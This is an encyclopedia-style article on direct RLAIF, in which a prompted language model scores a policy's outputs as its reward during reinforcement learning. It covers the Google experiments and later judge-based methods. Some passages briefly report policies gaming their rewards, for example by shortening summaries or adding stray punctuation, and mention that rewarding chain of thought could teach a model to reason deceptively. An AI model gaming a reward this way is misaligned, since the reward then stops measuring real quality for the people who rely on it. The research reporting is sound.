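# Direct RLAIF (d-RLAIF): using an off-the-shelf language model as the reward during reinforcement learning

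## Before direct scoring: training on human and AI preference labels (to 2023)

Direct RLAIF (d-RLAIF) trains a language model by reinforcement learning, using scores from a second, prompted language model as the reward. The second model scores each response as it is produced during training, without the need to train a separate reward model.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard procedure for fitting a language model to people's preferences. Direct RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) is a shortened form of it. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024), a paper mostly about whether a language model can replace the people who label training data.

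### The three stages of RLHF

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used an influential early version of the procedure in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) to train models to summarize Reddit posts. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they took a model that could already predict text and trained it further to imitate example answers, in this case summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. Later stages start from the resulting model, called the SFT baseline, and later results are usually measured against it.

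Imitation only goes so far. Good examples are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or politeness there is no single correct answer to copy. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey of the field. The second stage relies on this. Annotators read a prompt x with two responses and pick the better one. Researchers then train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and one response and returns a single number r(x, y), by minimizing this loss over all the pairs:

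−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here y_w is the response the annotator preferred, y_l is the other response, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula subtracts the score of y_l from the score of y_w and applies σ to estimate the probability that a person would prefer y_w. The lower that probability, the higher the loss. Equal scores give a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if y_w scores 2 points higher and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing, and a score is meaningful only relative to the reward model's other scores.

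In the third stage the model under training, now called the policy, writes responses to a stream of prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In Google's notation the algorithm maximizes the average of

(1 − β) · r(x, y) − β · KL(π_RL ‖ π_SFT)

The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities (π_RL) have moved from those of the SFT baseline (π_SFT), and β, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the penalty. Google used a β of 0.05. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing into one kind of answer and keeps its responses close to those the reward model was trained on.

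The second reason matters because a reward model only approximates human judgment and becomes unreliable when a policy is optimized too heavily against it. The OpenAI team trained a series of policies against an early reward model, gradually loosening the penalty, and asked labelers to compare the resulting summaries with those written by the Reddit users. Quality rose under light optimization but then fell, and under the heaviest optimization the reward model's scores were inversely related to human preferences.

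The procedure worked well with a sensible penalty. Labelers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a purely supervised model about ten times its size. Producing the training labels took thousands of hours of paid work.

### Letting a language model write the labels

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, was the first work to use a model for part of the labelling. The researchers wrote 16 short principles about harmlessness and had a model produce two responses to each of a large set of mostly hostile prompts. They then asked a second model, in a multiple-choice question, which response was better according to one randomly chosen principle, and used the probabilities it gave to the two options as the label. They mixed 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296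 human comparisons on helpfulness, trained one reward model on the mixture and ran reinforcement learning as in RLHF. Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant more harmless than assistants that Anthropic had trained on human harmlessness labels.

The experiment did not isolate the effect of AI labels, so despite their apparent win, it left open whether they are as good as human labels when all else is equal. The reward model combined human and AI judgments. The AI-feedback runs also started from a model already fine-tuned on its own revised, less harmful answers, while the human-feedback runs started from a plain pretrained model. The human labels were at a further disadvantage because they dated from a period when Anthropic's instructions had led crowdworkers to favor evasive replies, whereas the crowdworkers who judged the finished assistants were told to mark evasiveness down.

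In what Lee and colleagues call canonical RLAIF, all three stages of RLHF stay in place and only the source of the preference labels changes. The labeler is an off-the-shelf language model, meaning one trained for general use and not fine-tuned for grading. Its prompt contains instructions, then the original text, two numbered candidates and a final cue such as "Preferred Summary=". For summaries, the instructions define coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. In the version that performed best on summaries, the labeler first writes a comparison of the candidates, which the researchers add to the prompt before the final cue.

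The researchers take the labeler's preference from the probabilities it assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token (unit of text), without having it write a verdict. They rescale the two probabilities to add up to one.

The labelers' preferences depended a good deal on the order in which they saw the two candidates. The labelers came from PaLM 2, a family of Google models in several sizes. When the team swapped the candidates and asked again, the large model (PaLM 2 L) chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, and the extra-small one (PaLM 2 XS) did so in 56%, nearly always picking whichever candidate came second. To cancel this position bias, the researchers run each pair through the labeler twice, once in each order, and average the results. If summary A gets 0.8 in first place and 0.4 in second place, the label is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. If a labeler chooses by position alone,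 averaging produces labels near 0.5, which give the reward model no information about which candidate is better.

A label like 0.6 to 0.4 is a soft label, which records how strongly the labeler preferred one response to the other. Bai and colleagues found that soft labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones when the labeler answered without first reasoning in writing. The reward model learns from soft labels through a cross-entropy loss, which is lowest when the probabilities implied by its scores for the two responses match the labeler's. For a label of 1 to 0, this is the RLHF loss given above.

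On summaries, PaLM 2 L with its best prompt agreed with the human label 78% of the time. Lee and colleagues compared this with the 73–77% agreement that the OpenAI team had measured among people. The comparison probably makes PaLM 2 L look slightly better than it should, because Google's test included only pairs that the human annotators had been confident about.

### Google's comparison of human and AI labels

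The three tasks in the main experiment were summarizing Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. The human labels came from existing public datasets. About 92,000 summary comparisons came from OpenAI, and two dialogue sets of more than 40,000 comparisons each came from Anthropic, which had released them with *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). For the RLAIF runs, PaLM 2 L relabeled the same pairs. The policy and the reward model were both PaLM 2 XS in every run, so the labeler was much larger than the models it helped train.

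Human raters did the final grading by ranking several policies' responses to the same prompt, without ties. For harmlessness, they marked each response separately as harmful or harmless. Three raters judged each of about 2,000 rating instances. They agreed reasonably well, with a Kendall's W between 0.6 and 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Human evaluation | As rated | Corrected for length |
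|---|---|---|
| Summaries: RLAIF preferred to SFT | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: RLHF preferred to SFT | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 47% |
| Helpfulness: RLAIF preferred to SFT | 63% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: RLHF preferred to SFT | 64% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless responses: SFT | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless responses: RLHF | 76% | 78% |
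| Harmless responses: RLAIF | 88% | 91% |

On summaries and helpfulness, the difference between training on human labels and training on AI labels was not statistically significant, which rules out a large gap but not a small one. On harmlessness, RLAIF was significantly better.

Both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the baseline (164 characters on average for RLAIF and 161 for RLHF, against 132), and raters tend to prefer longer summaries. When Lee and colleagues estimated the win rates at equal length, more than half of the policies' advantage over the baseline on summaries disappeared. They call the correction imperfect. It hardly changes the comparison between RLAIF and RLHF, because those two policies wrote summaries of nearly the same length.

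The reward models trained on AI labels predicted human preferences on held-out pairs less accurately than those trained on human labels (74.2% against 79.3% for summaries, and 67.8% against 76.0% for helpfulness), yet the policies trained against them were just as good. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is evidently a poor predictor of how useful a reward model will be during reinforcement learning.

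The 12-point margin on harmlessness calls for caution because Google's experiment compared one well-tuned prompt with one particular set of human labels, and better labels might have closed the gap. Anthropic's crowdworkers had built that dataset by trying to provoke bad behavior and choosing the *more* harmful of two replies, which Bai and colleagues themselves considered a poor way to teach a model what a good reply looks like. Still, the experiment was good evidence that prompting a large model instead of paying annotators works on tasks like these.

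### Staleness

Whether humans or an AI model write the preference labels, a reward model trained only once learns from responses that the policy, or models like it, produced before reinforcement learning began. As training changes the policy, its responses look less like those the reward model was trained on, and the scores become less reliable. Lee and colleagues call such a reward model "stale".

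Their evidence for this is Anthropic's work on human feedback. Bai and colleagues split their human comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then optimized a policy against one model and checked its progress with the other. The two models agreed until roughly 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training gave clearly higher scores. The team attributed this to a shortage of data at the top of the score range, where a well-trained policy's responses end up. In a further analysis, they traced a significant part of the problem to the shift in the policy's responses. Other causes may have contributed, and a reward model can also be wrong about familiar responses.

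The known remedy is to keep retraining. Roughly every week, Anthropic had crowdworkers compare responses from its newest policies, added these comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies. To check that the benefit did not come only from having more data, the team ran two trainings that differed only in their data, with about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only the original comparisons, and the other used equal parts original comparisons, comparisons of responses that an earlier reward model had rated best of several, and comparisons of responses from the retrained policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

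*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review of the method, describes this cycle as effective but expensive and slow. AI labels remove the need for crowdworkers, and *Constitutional AI* had already proposed automating the whole loop, but every round still needs new responses, new labels and a new reward model. Google instead had the off-the-shelf model score responses during reinforcement learning, so there was no reward model to become outdated.

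### Earlier rewards from language models

Two earlier studies, both cited as inspiration by the Google paper, had already taken rewards from language models without collecting human preference labels on the policy's outputs. *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (2024), a review of work combining reinforcement learning and large language models, credits Kwon, Xie and colleagues' *Reward Design with Language Models* (2023) with the first use of a large language model to design an agent's reward. They prompted OpenAI's GPT-3 with a description of a task, a user's goal (stated outright or shown through a few examples), a written account of what the agent had just done, and a question asking whether this met the goal. A small program converted the answer into a reward of 1 or 0.

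The agents played bargaining games and simple two-player games. In the hardest task, they negotiated over books, hats and balls in a given style, such as "stubborn" or "competitive". With three examples in the prompt, GPT-3's rewards for this task were right 90% of the time on average, compared with 50% for a supervised model trained on the same examples. Agents trained on GPT-3's rewards reached 80% accuracy, close to the 84% of agents trained on the true reward. This was already direct scoring by an off-the-shelf model, the central idea of d-RLAIF. But the agents were small and specialized, not large language models writing free text. The reward was also only yes or no, which Kwon and colleagues listed as a limitation. They suggested using the probabilities the model assigns to each word instead.

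Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used a probability as the reward for a policy that wrote free text. The reward was the log-probability that an 11-billion-parameter language model assigned to the judgment that a news article entails its summary, meaning that the summary follows from the article. A KL penalty kept the policy near its supervised starting point, much as in RLHF. Raters evaluated summaries of 100 articles. They found 56.6% of the policy's summaries fully supported by the article, up from 27.3% for the supervised model, and 61% concise, up from 35%.

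That scoring model was not off-the-shelf. Its developers had fine-tuned it on entailment judgments, and it could assess only entailment. Errors it missed persisted in the policy's output. Most of the remaining unsupported summaries contained small invented details, such as a name or a job title, and the classifier had passed most of those. The smallest policy, at 220 million parameters, scored well by cutting its summaries to about half the length of the reference ones, which left fewer claims to get wrong. Neither study had a general-purpose model grade free text for overall quality on a scale finer than yes or no, which is the combination Google tried.

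## How direct RLAIF works and what Google's experiments showed (2023–2024)

The first version of Google's paper, from September 2023, dealt only with summaries and did not test direct scoring. A revision in December added an experiment with direct scoring, which it called "direct RLAIF". The abbreviation d-RLAIF appeared in the version that Lee and colleagues published in 2024 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

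### From a prompt to a reward

In the main d-RLAIF experiment, the policy learned to summarize Reddit posts. After the policy wrote each summary, the training program put the post and the summary into a prompt for a second model, the judge. The prompt described the judge as an expert summary rater and instructed it to give a score from 1 to 10, "with 1 being awful and 10 being a perfect SUMMARY". It ended with the cue "SCORE:". These instructions were much shorter than the ones Google had written for its labeler in canonical RLAIF. They did not define coherence, accuracy or coverage, or require any reasoning before the score.

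Direct RLAIF uses pointwise scoring, in which the judge scores one response at a time, whereas the labelers in canonical RLAIF made pairwise choices between responses.

The judge does not write its score out. The program reads off the probability that the judge assigns to each of the ten possible scores as the continuation of the prompt, rescales the ten probabilities so that they add up to one, and computes an average:

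s = Σ i · P(i), for i from 1 to 10

Here P(i) is the rescaled probability of score i. The program then converts s to the range from −1 to 1 to get the reward. If the conversion is linear, which is the simplest reading, the reward is (2s − 11)/9, so a score of 1 becomes −1 and a score of 10 becomes 1.

Two invented summaries of the same post illustrate the effect of averaging:

| | P(6) | P(7) | P(8) | Likeliest score | Average score | Reward |
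|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 7 | 7.1 | 0.36 |
| Summary B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 7 | 7.3 | 0.40 |

Using the average score gives B a slightly higher reward. If the reward were the judge's most likely score instead, both summaries would get a 7 and the policy would learn nothing from the difference between them.

Later tests of judges support this choice. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the average score with the most likely score on pairs of responses for which the better one was known. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, the most likely scores tied on 35% of the pairs in one standard test set, and the average picked the better response in 69% of those ties.

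They also found that asking a judge to reason in writing before giving a pointwise score often made it less accurate. After reasoning, the judge tended to put most of its probability on a single score, so averaging added little information. With averaged scores, Llama-3.1-8B was 73% accurate when it reasoned first and 79% accurate when it didn't, which suggests that Google's bare prompt suited its formula. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that probability-weighted scores usually beat the single likeliest score, but the best range of scores varied by judge and dataset, so it is less clear how much the choice of a 1-to-10 scale matters. Both studies measured how well judges grade, and neither used the grades to train a policy.

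### From a reward to an update

Google trained the policy with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992. The judge scores only finished summaries, so every token in a summary shares the same reward r. A value function, which is a learned estimate of the reward still to come, predicts r from the post and the text written so far. The policy then minimizes

−Σ log π(a_t | x_t) · (r − V(x_t))

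where the sum runs over the tokens of the summary, a_t is the token the policy chose at step t, x_t is the post plus everything written before that token, and V(x_t) is the predicted reward. Suppose the prediction is 0.38 throughout both summaries in the example. Summary B beats it by 0.02, so the update makes B's tokens more likely. Summary A falls short by about 0.02, so its tokens become less likely.

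The researchers added the usual KL penalty with a β of 0.05. The judge's reward can never exceed 1, whereas an ordinary reward model's scores have no upper limit, so the penalty firmly limits how far the policy can move from the SFT baseline and still improve on the full objective. If the baseline's summaries already earn 0.36 on average, perfect scores would raise the weighted reward by 0.95 × 0.64, or about 0.61. A KL divergence of 12 adds a penalty of 0.05 × 12 = 0.60. Beyond roughly that distance, the policy does worse on the full objective than the baseline, even with perfect scores.

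Training ran for eight epochs, or passes through the posts, in batches of 128. From each run, the researchers took four saved versions of the policy that earned high rewards on validation posts. They had an off-the-shelf model compare each version's summaries with the SFT baseline's, read a dozen examples themselves and picked the best version. They also removed the stray periods and spaces that RLHF and RLAIF policies often put at the end of their summaries, possibly a mild case of reward hacking (raising the reward without improving what it was meant to measure). Both steps are sensible, but they mean that human evaluators judged cleaned-up summaries from a selected version of the policy. The evaluations therefore don't show how quality would have changed if training had continued.

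### Results

The judge was PaLM 2 XS, the same size as the policy. Lee and colleagues compared this setup with a canonical RLAIF run that used PaLM 2 XS as the labeler, which they call same-size RLAIF.

| Human evaluation | As rated | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: d-RLAIF preferred to SFT | 74% | 65% |
| Summaries: same-size RLAIF preferred to SFT | 68% | 59% |
| Summaries: d-RLAIF preferred to same-size RLAIF | 60% | 56% |
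| Helpfulness: d-RLAIF preferred to SFT | 66% | – |

Before the correction for summary length, d-RLAIF's lead over same-size RLAIF was statistically significant, both in the win rates over SFT and in the side-by-side comparison. To correct for length, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicts a rater's choice from the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, then used its prediction for summaries of equal length. This lowered both win rates over SFT by nine points, so the gap between them stayed at six points. In the side-by-side comparison, d-RLAIF's win rate fell from 60% to 56%.

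On helpfulness, the judge was the same checkpoint (saved copy) of PaLM 2 XS that the policy started from. The policy therefore improved using only scores from an unchanged copy of its starting model. In their ICML slides, Lee and colleagues compare d-RLAIF's 66% with the 63% that canonical RLAIF achieved using labels from PaLM 2 L. The two figures come from separate comparisons with the SFT baseline, so a three-point difference is weak evidence that d-RLAIF was better. The more notable result is that d-RLAIF did about as well with a much smaller model as the judge.

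The team did not ask raters to compare d-RLAIF directly with RLHF, but comparisons of each with SFT on summaries suggest that the two methods are about equally good. Raters preferred RLHF to SFT 73% of the time in one evaluation and 74% in another, and they preferred d-RLAIF to SFT 74% of the time. After the length correction, the figures are 61% and 67% for RLHF and 65% for d-RLAIF. The figure for canonical RLAIF with PaLM 2 L as the labeler also changed between evaluations, from 59% to 63%.

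These swings of four to six points are about as large as the difference between the win rates of d-RLAIF and same-size RLAIF over SFT. The side-by-side comparison is therefore better evidence that d-RLAIF was ahead, and its lead there was modest after correction. Lee and colleagues did not test d-RLAIF on harmlessness, where canonical RLAIF had its clearest advantage over RLHF.

### Why direct scoring did better

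Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons why direct scoring may work better than a trained reward model. Training a reward model to imitate a labeler is a form of distillation, which may lose some of the labeler's information. Direct scoring also avoids staleness, where a reward model becomes less accurate as the policy's outputs drift from the data the reward model was trained on.

Both are plausible, but the experiment cannot separate them from a third possibility. Unlike d-RLAIF, the same-size run relied on pairwise labels as well as a reward model, and PaLM 2 XS was bad at producing those labels.

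| Labeler | Agreement with human labels | Same position chosen after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 18% |
| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | 21% |
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 56% |

Guessing would give 50% agreement, so PaLM 2 XS was less than 13 points better than chance. Its position bias probably also made many of its labels uninformative. Pointwise scoring avoids this bias because the model sees only one summary at a time. Perhaps d-RLAIF won because PaLM 2 XS is better at grading one summary than at choosing between two.

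Later work makes this more likely. Wang and colleagues found that small judges were often more accurate when they scored each response separately (pointwise) than when they picked the better of two (pairwise). Llama-3.1-8B reached 79% accuracy with averaged pointwise scores and at best 74% pairwise. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4o did better pairwise, with 91% compared with 88% pointwise. The researchers think only a capable judge can make good use of seeing both responses at once.

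Pairwise judges are also easier to distract. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues rewrote the response that a judge had ranked lower to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge then switched its preference to the rewritten response in about 35% of cases when it compared the two directly, but in only 9% when it scored each response separately, using the same weighted average as Google. The pattern held for all four judges tested, which ranged from 3 to 72 billion parameters, so a larger labeler would not necessarily have removed this weakness from the same-size run.

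In Google's experiments, the reward model trained on PaLM 2 XS's labels agreed with human preferences on 66.4% of held-out pairs, while the labels themselves agreed on only 62.7%. The two test sets were different, but the labeler's should have been easier because it contained only pairs on which the human annotators were confident. A model trained on many noisy labels can average out some of their errors, and this one apparently did. That counts against the idea that distillation lost useful information, at least with a labeler this weak.

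Poor labels may not fully explain the result either. Canonical RLAIF had the same length-corrected win rate over SFT, 59%, whether the labels came from PaLM 2 XS or from the far more accurate PaLM 2 L. If poor labels alone had limited the same-size run, better ones should have raised the win rate. But these figures are noisy, and another of Google's experiments suggests that label quality does matter. The team trained two policies on sets of PaLM 2 L labels that differed only in the labeler's prompt. One set agreed with human preferences 78.0% of the time and the other 76.1%. Raters preferred the policy trained on the better labels 59% of the time, or 55% after correction for length.

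A cleaner control would be a reward model trained on scores from 1 to 10 that PaLM 2 XS gave to a fixed set of summaries. D-RLAIF would then differ from the control only in scoring the policy's summaries directly. Retraining the reward model at intervals on fresh summaries would show how much of any remaining gap came from staleness. Lee and colleagues ran neither comparison, so their result supports the whole d-RLAIF procedure with a small judge but doesn't establish why it worked.

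### What direct scoring costs

The paper's estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones applies to the pairwise labels used in canonical RLAIF. Lee and colleagues based it on OpenAI's 2023 prices for GPT-4. Each label took two calls, one for each order of the candidates, and each call used 830 tokens of prompt and 61 tokens of written reasoning, for a total of $0.06 per label. For human labels they used Google Cloud's rate of about $0.11 per 50 words, which gives $0.67 for a post and two summaries totaling 304 words. At those prices, 92,000 labels would cost a little over $5,000 from the model and about $62,000 from people. The estimate excludes the cost of training annotators and setting up the labeling system.

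D-RLAIF needs no preference labels, but the judge has to score every summary the policy generates during training. The paper doesn't give the total number of judge calls. As a rough estimate, eight epochs over the 117,000 or so available training posts, with one summary per post, would take about 940,000 calls. Labeling 92,000 preference pairs in both orders takes about 184,000, roughly a fifth as many.

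This comparison makes d-RLAIF look more compute-intensive than it was in Google's setup. Canonical RLAIF also has to score those 940,000 summaries, but with a reward model. Google's reward model was a PaLM 2 XS, so a judge of the same size should use about the same compute per summary, plus a little to read the instructions. With d-RLAIF, Google also skipped all the labeling calls and the two to three epochs of reward-model training.

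Lee and colleagues chose PaLM 2 XS as the judge because running a large model throughout reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute. In canonical RLAIF, a large labeler labels the data once, and researchers can reuse the labels in later runs. With d-RLAIF, they have to run the judge again in every run, including the failed ones. The judge that takes the least compute is also likely to be the least capable, so some of d-RLAIF's compute savings come with a lower-quality reward.

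Later training runs give a better idea of how much compute larger judges need. In *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), a 117-billion-parameter judge graded each step of a model's web searches. Training took 11.7 hours on five GPUs, compared with 8.8 hours on four for a standard run without the judge, an increase of about 66% in GPU-hours. Judges that reason at length before scoring need even more compute. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues gave theirs four GPU nodes, as many as they used to train the policy.

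Some of this expense comes from idle hardware. *RollPacker* (2025) reports that many systems reserve a fixed share of their GPUs, such as a quarter, for the judge. Its system instead runs the judge on the same GPUs as the policy. Another way to save money is to return to training a specialized scorer. In a fact-checking experiment in *DecomposeRL* (2026), a run with a 32-billion-parameter judge took 240 GPU-hours. With eight small judges trained for the task, totaling about 3.2 billion parameters, the run took 48 GPU-hours, plus about 24 to train the judges. Average accuracy on the main tests fell only from 86.3% to 85.8%. The small judges need training only once, so the saving grows with each further run.

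## How language-model judges came to be used as rewards (2024–2026)

From 2024 on, researchers tried many other ways of using a language model to provide rewards during training. Some kept d-RLAIF's frozen, prompted judge. Others gave the judge a reference answer or a list of criteria, or trained it to grade before using it.

### Online feedback and self-judging

One early variant replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a reward model. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, DPO minimizes

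−log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))])

Here π is the current policy, π₀ is the SFT baseline and β is a scaling factor. The bracket measures how much more the policy has raised the probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one. When training starts, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of y⁺ and halves that of y⁻, the bracket rises to about 1.39 and, with a β of 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63.

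DPO normally uses pairs of responses collected in advance, often from other models, so the policy never gets feedback on its own new responses. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, replaced the fixed pairs with fresh ones. At each step the policy, a PaLM 2 XS, writes two responses to a prompt. PaLM 2 L compares them twice, once in each order, and the average of the two results determines which response is preferred. The DPO loss then updates the policy. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, cited RLAIF as its inspiration and reused a labeler prompt from Lee and colleagues.

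As in d-RLAIF, a frozen off-the-shelf model judges responses as the policy produces them. But the model only picks which of two responses the update favors, and does not supply a numerical reward.

Human raters preferred online DPO to offline DPO on 64% of summaries and offline DPO on 8%, with ties on the rest. On harmlessness, the split was 60% to 4%. In a four-way comparison on summaries, raters chose online DPO 58% of the time and offline DPO, RLHF or canonical RLAIF a combined 16%, with ties on the other 26%. Online DPO differs from RLHF and RLAIF in its loss as well as its source of feedback, so the four-way result doesn't show how much the fresh judgments contributed. Online and offline DPO are more comparable because they use the same loss, although the offline pairs carried human labels.

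The researchers could also change the policy's behavior simply by editing the judge's prompt. When they told the judge to prefer shorter responses, the average length fell from about 120 tokens to about 40, and quality stayed above that of the SFT baseline. A conventional reward model would have needed new labels and retraining.

At about the same time, Yuan and colleagues proposed self-rewarding language models, in which the policy writes several responses to a prompt and scores each one out of five. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses become a preference pair for DPO, and the updated model judges the next round. The judge therefore changes with the policy, whereas in Google's helpfulness experiment it was a frozen copy of the starting model.

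OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues described in December 2024, used a judge to reward safe behavior during reinforcement learning. The judge, a reasoning model, received the user's prompt, the policy's answer and OpenAI's written safety rules, and returned a score that formed part of the reward. OpenAI withheld the policy's chain of thought from the judge because rewarding it could teach the policy to reason deceptively.

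### GRPO and tied scores

Most of the later experiments update the policy with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Google's version of REINFORCE needed a value function to predict the reward, and so does PPO, the algorithm that early RLHF work made popular. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, points out that PPO's value function is itself a large language model that has to be trained alongside the policy. GRPO does without one. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, often eight, and the algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group:

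A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A_i is called the advantage. As in REINFORCE, its sign determines whether the response becomes more or less likely. The algorithm also limits how much any one update can change a token's probability.

Suppose a judge gives six responses a reward of 0.8, one 0.6 and one 0. The mean is 0.675 and the standard deviation about 0.26, so the advantages are 0.47 for each of the six, −0.28 for the seventh and −2.56 for the last. The policy learns to avoid the last response but not which of the six is best. If all eight responses get 0.8, the standard deviation is zero and the advantage is undefined. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual practice of setting every advantage to zero in that case, so the policy gets no learning signal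 from any of the eight responses.

Google's probability-weighted score would rarely produce an exact tie, but GRPO enlarges small differences between such scores because it divides by the standard deviation. Four rewards of 0.36 and four of 0.40 give advantages of −1 and 1, the same as four rewards of 0 and four of 1. If the 0.04 difference is noise in the judge's probabilities, the policy learns from it as strongly as it would from a real difference.

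### Rubrics and reference answers

Google's judge had to decide for itself what made a summary "perfect". A rubric replaces that general instruction with a list of weighted criteria, usually written for one particular question. The judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the program computes

r = Σ w_k · z_k / Σ max(w_k, 0)

where w_k is the weight of criterion k, and z_k is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. Criteria that describe mistakes have negative weights. The denominator leaves these out, so a response that meets every good criterion and makes none of the listed mistakes earns a reward of 1.

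For example, a patient on blood thinners might ask whether it is safe to take ibuprofen. An invented rubric for the answer has three criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | 5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist | 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recommends a dose without knowing the patient's history | −2 | No | Yes | No |
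| Reward | | 8/8 = 1 | 3/8 = 0.375 | 3/8 = 0.375 |

B gives the crucial warning and then a risky recommendation, and C is harmless but leaves out the main danger, yet both get the same reward. Ties are common because short rubrics with yes-or-no criteria allow only a few possible totals.

Researchers often have another model write the rubrics. In *RankBuffer* (2026), a DeepSeek model read each question along with seven ranked responses and wrote three to five criteria, weighted from 1 to 5, which stayed fixed throughout training. An off-the-shelf judge can still do the grading. In one experiment in *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini checked eight responses per question against each criterion.

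In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (September 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues tested how the form of the judge's verdict affects training. They trained two small Qwen models (open models from Alibaba) on medical and scientific questions, using either Qwen2.5-3B or OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the trained models on four test sets, which gave 16 comparisons for each change to the judge.

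In the first of these, the judge scored each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of answering true or false. This reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight training settings, and the share of completely uniform groups in seven. The resulting policies had higher average scores in 10 of the 16 comparisons. They scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, but in only three of the eight with the 3-billion-parameter judge. Most of the differences were small. One of the largest, on a test of research questions, was a rise from 0.557 to 0.589.

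When GPT-OSS-20B gave finer scores, from 0 to 10, it agreed less often with a majority vote of three stronger models on both the medical and the scientific questions. Yet the policies trained with those scores were usually better. As Google had found with its reward models, a judge's accuracy on fixed responses poorly predicted how well it worked as a reward.

The researchers also varied whether the judge wrote a critique. Giving the verdict first and the critique afterwards produced the best policy in 12 of 16 settings. Writing the critique first did best in three, and so did writing none. The researchers suggest that a weak judge's mistaken critique can mislead its verdict. That would explain why putting the verdict first works better than putting the critique first, but not why a critique written too late to affect the verdict works better than no critique. The last two setups differ only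 in what the prompt asks for, so some of the gaps in this study may come from wording or chance.

Checking each criterion in a separate call requires 40 calls for a single question with eight responses and five criteria. Putting all the criteria into one call avoids most of these calls, but it produced more uniform groups in every setting and better policies in only six of 16 comparisons. It also made the smaller judge more lenient, especially on criteria near the beginning and middle of the list.

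A rubric reward can be divided unevenly among the tokens of a response. In *Grad2Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a frozen copy of the starting policy as the judge, calculated how strongly each token influenced each verdict, and divided the reward in proportion. On research questions, a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.9 with this method and 65.9 with an ordinary reward for the whole response.

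Ong and colleagues compared rubrics with plain self-judging on four tests of social understanding. They trained the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B without using any correct answers from the training data.

| Source of the reward | Intent | Sentiment | Humor | User preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.3 | 64.9 | 63.1 | 44.7 |
| Policy judging its own answers | 57.3 | 67.4 | 60.4 | 46.7 |
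| Fixed rubrics | 55.6 | 65.0 | 64.7 | 56.5 |
| Evidence tests | 58.5 | 70.9 | 69.5 | 75.4 |

Rubrics were far better than self-judging on user preferences and somewhat better on humor, but slightly worse on the other two tests. The last row is the team's own method. For each pair of competing answers, a frozen copy of the starting policy writes specific observations that would favor one over the other. If the question is whether "Nice job" was praise or sarcasm, one observation might be that the speaker's tone contradicts the words. The same frozen model checks these observations against the recording or text, and responses that give the best-supported answer earn a reward of 1. The method used no stronger model, so the large gains came from improving what the judge was asked to check.

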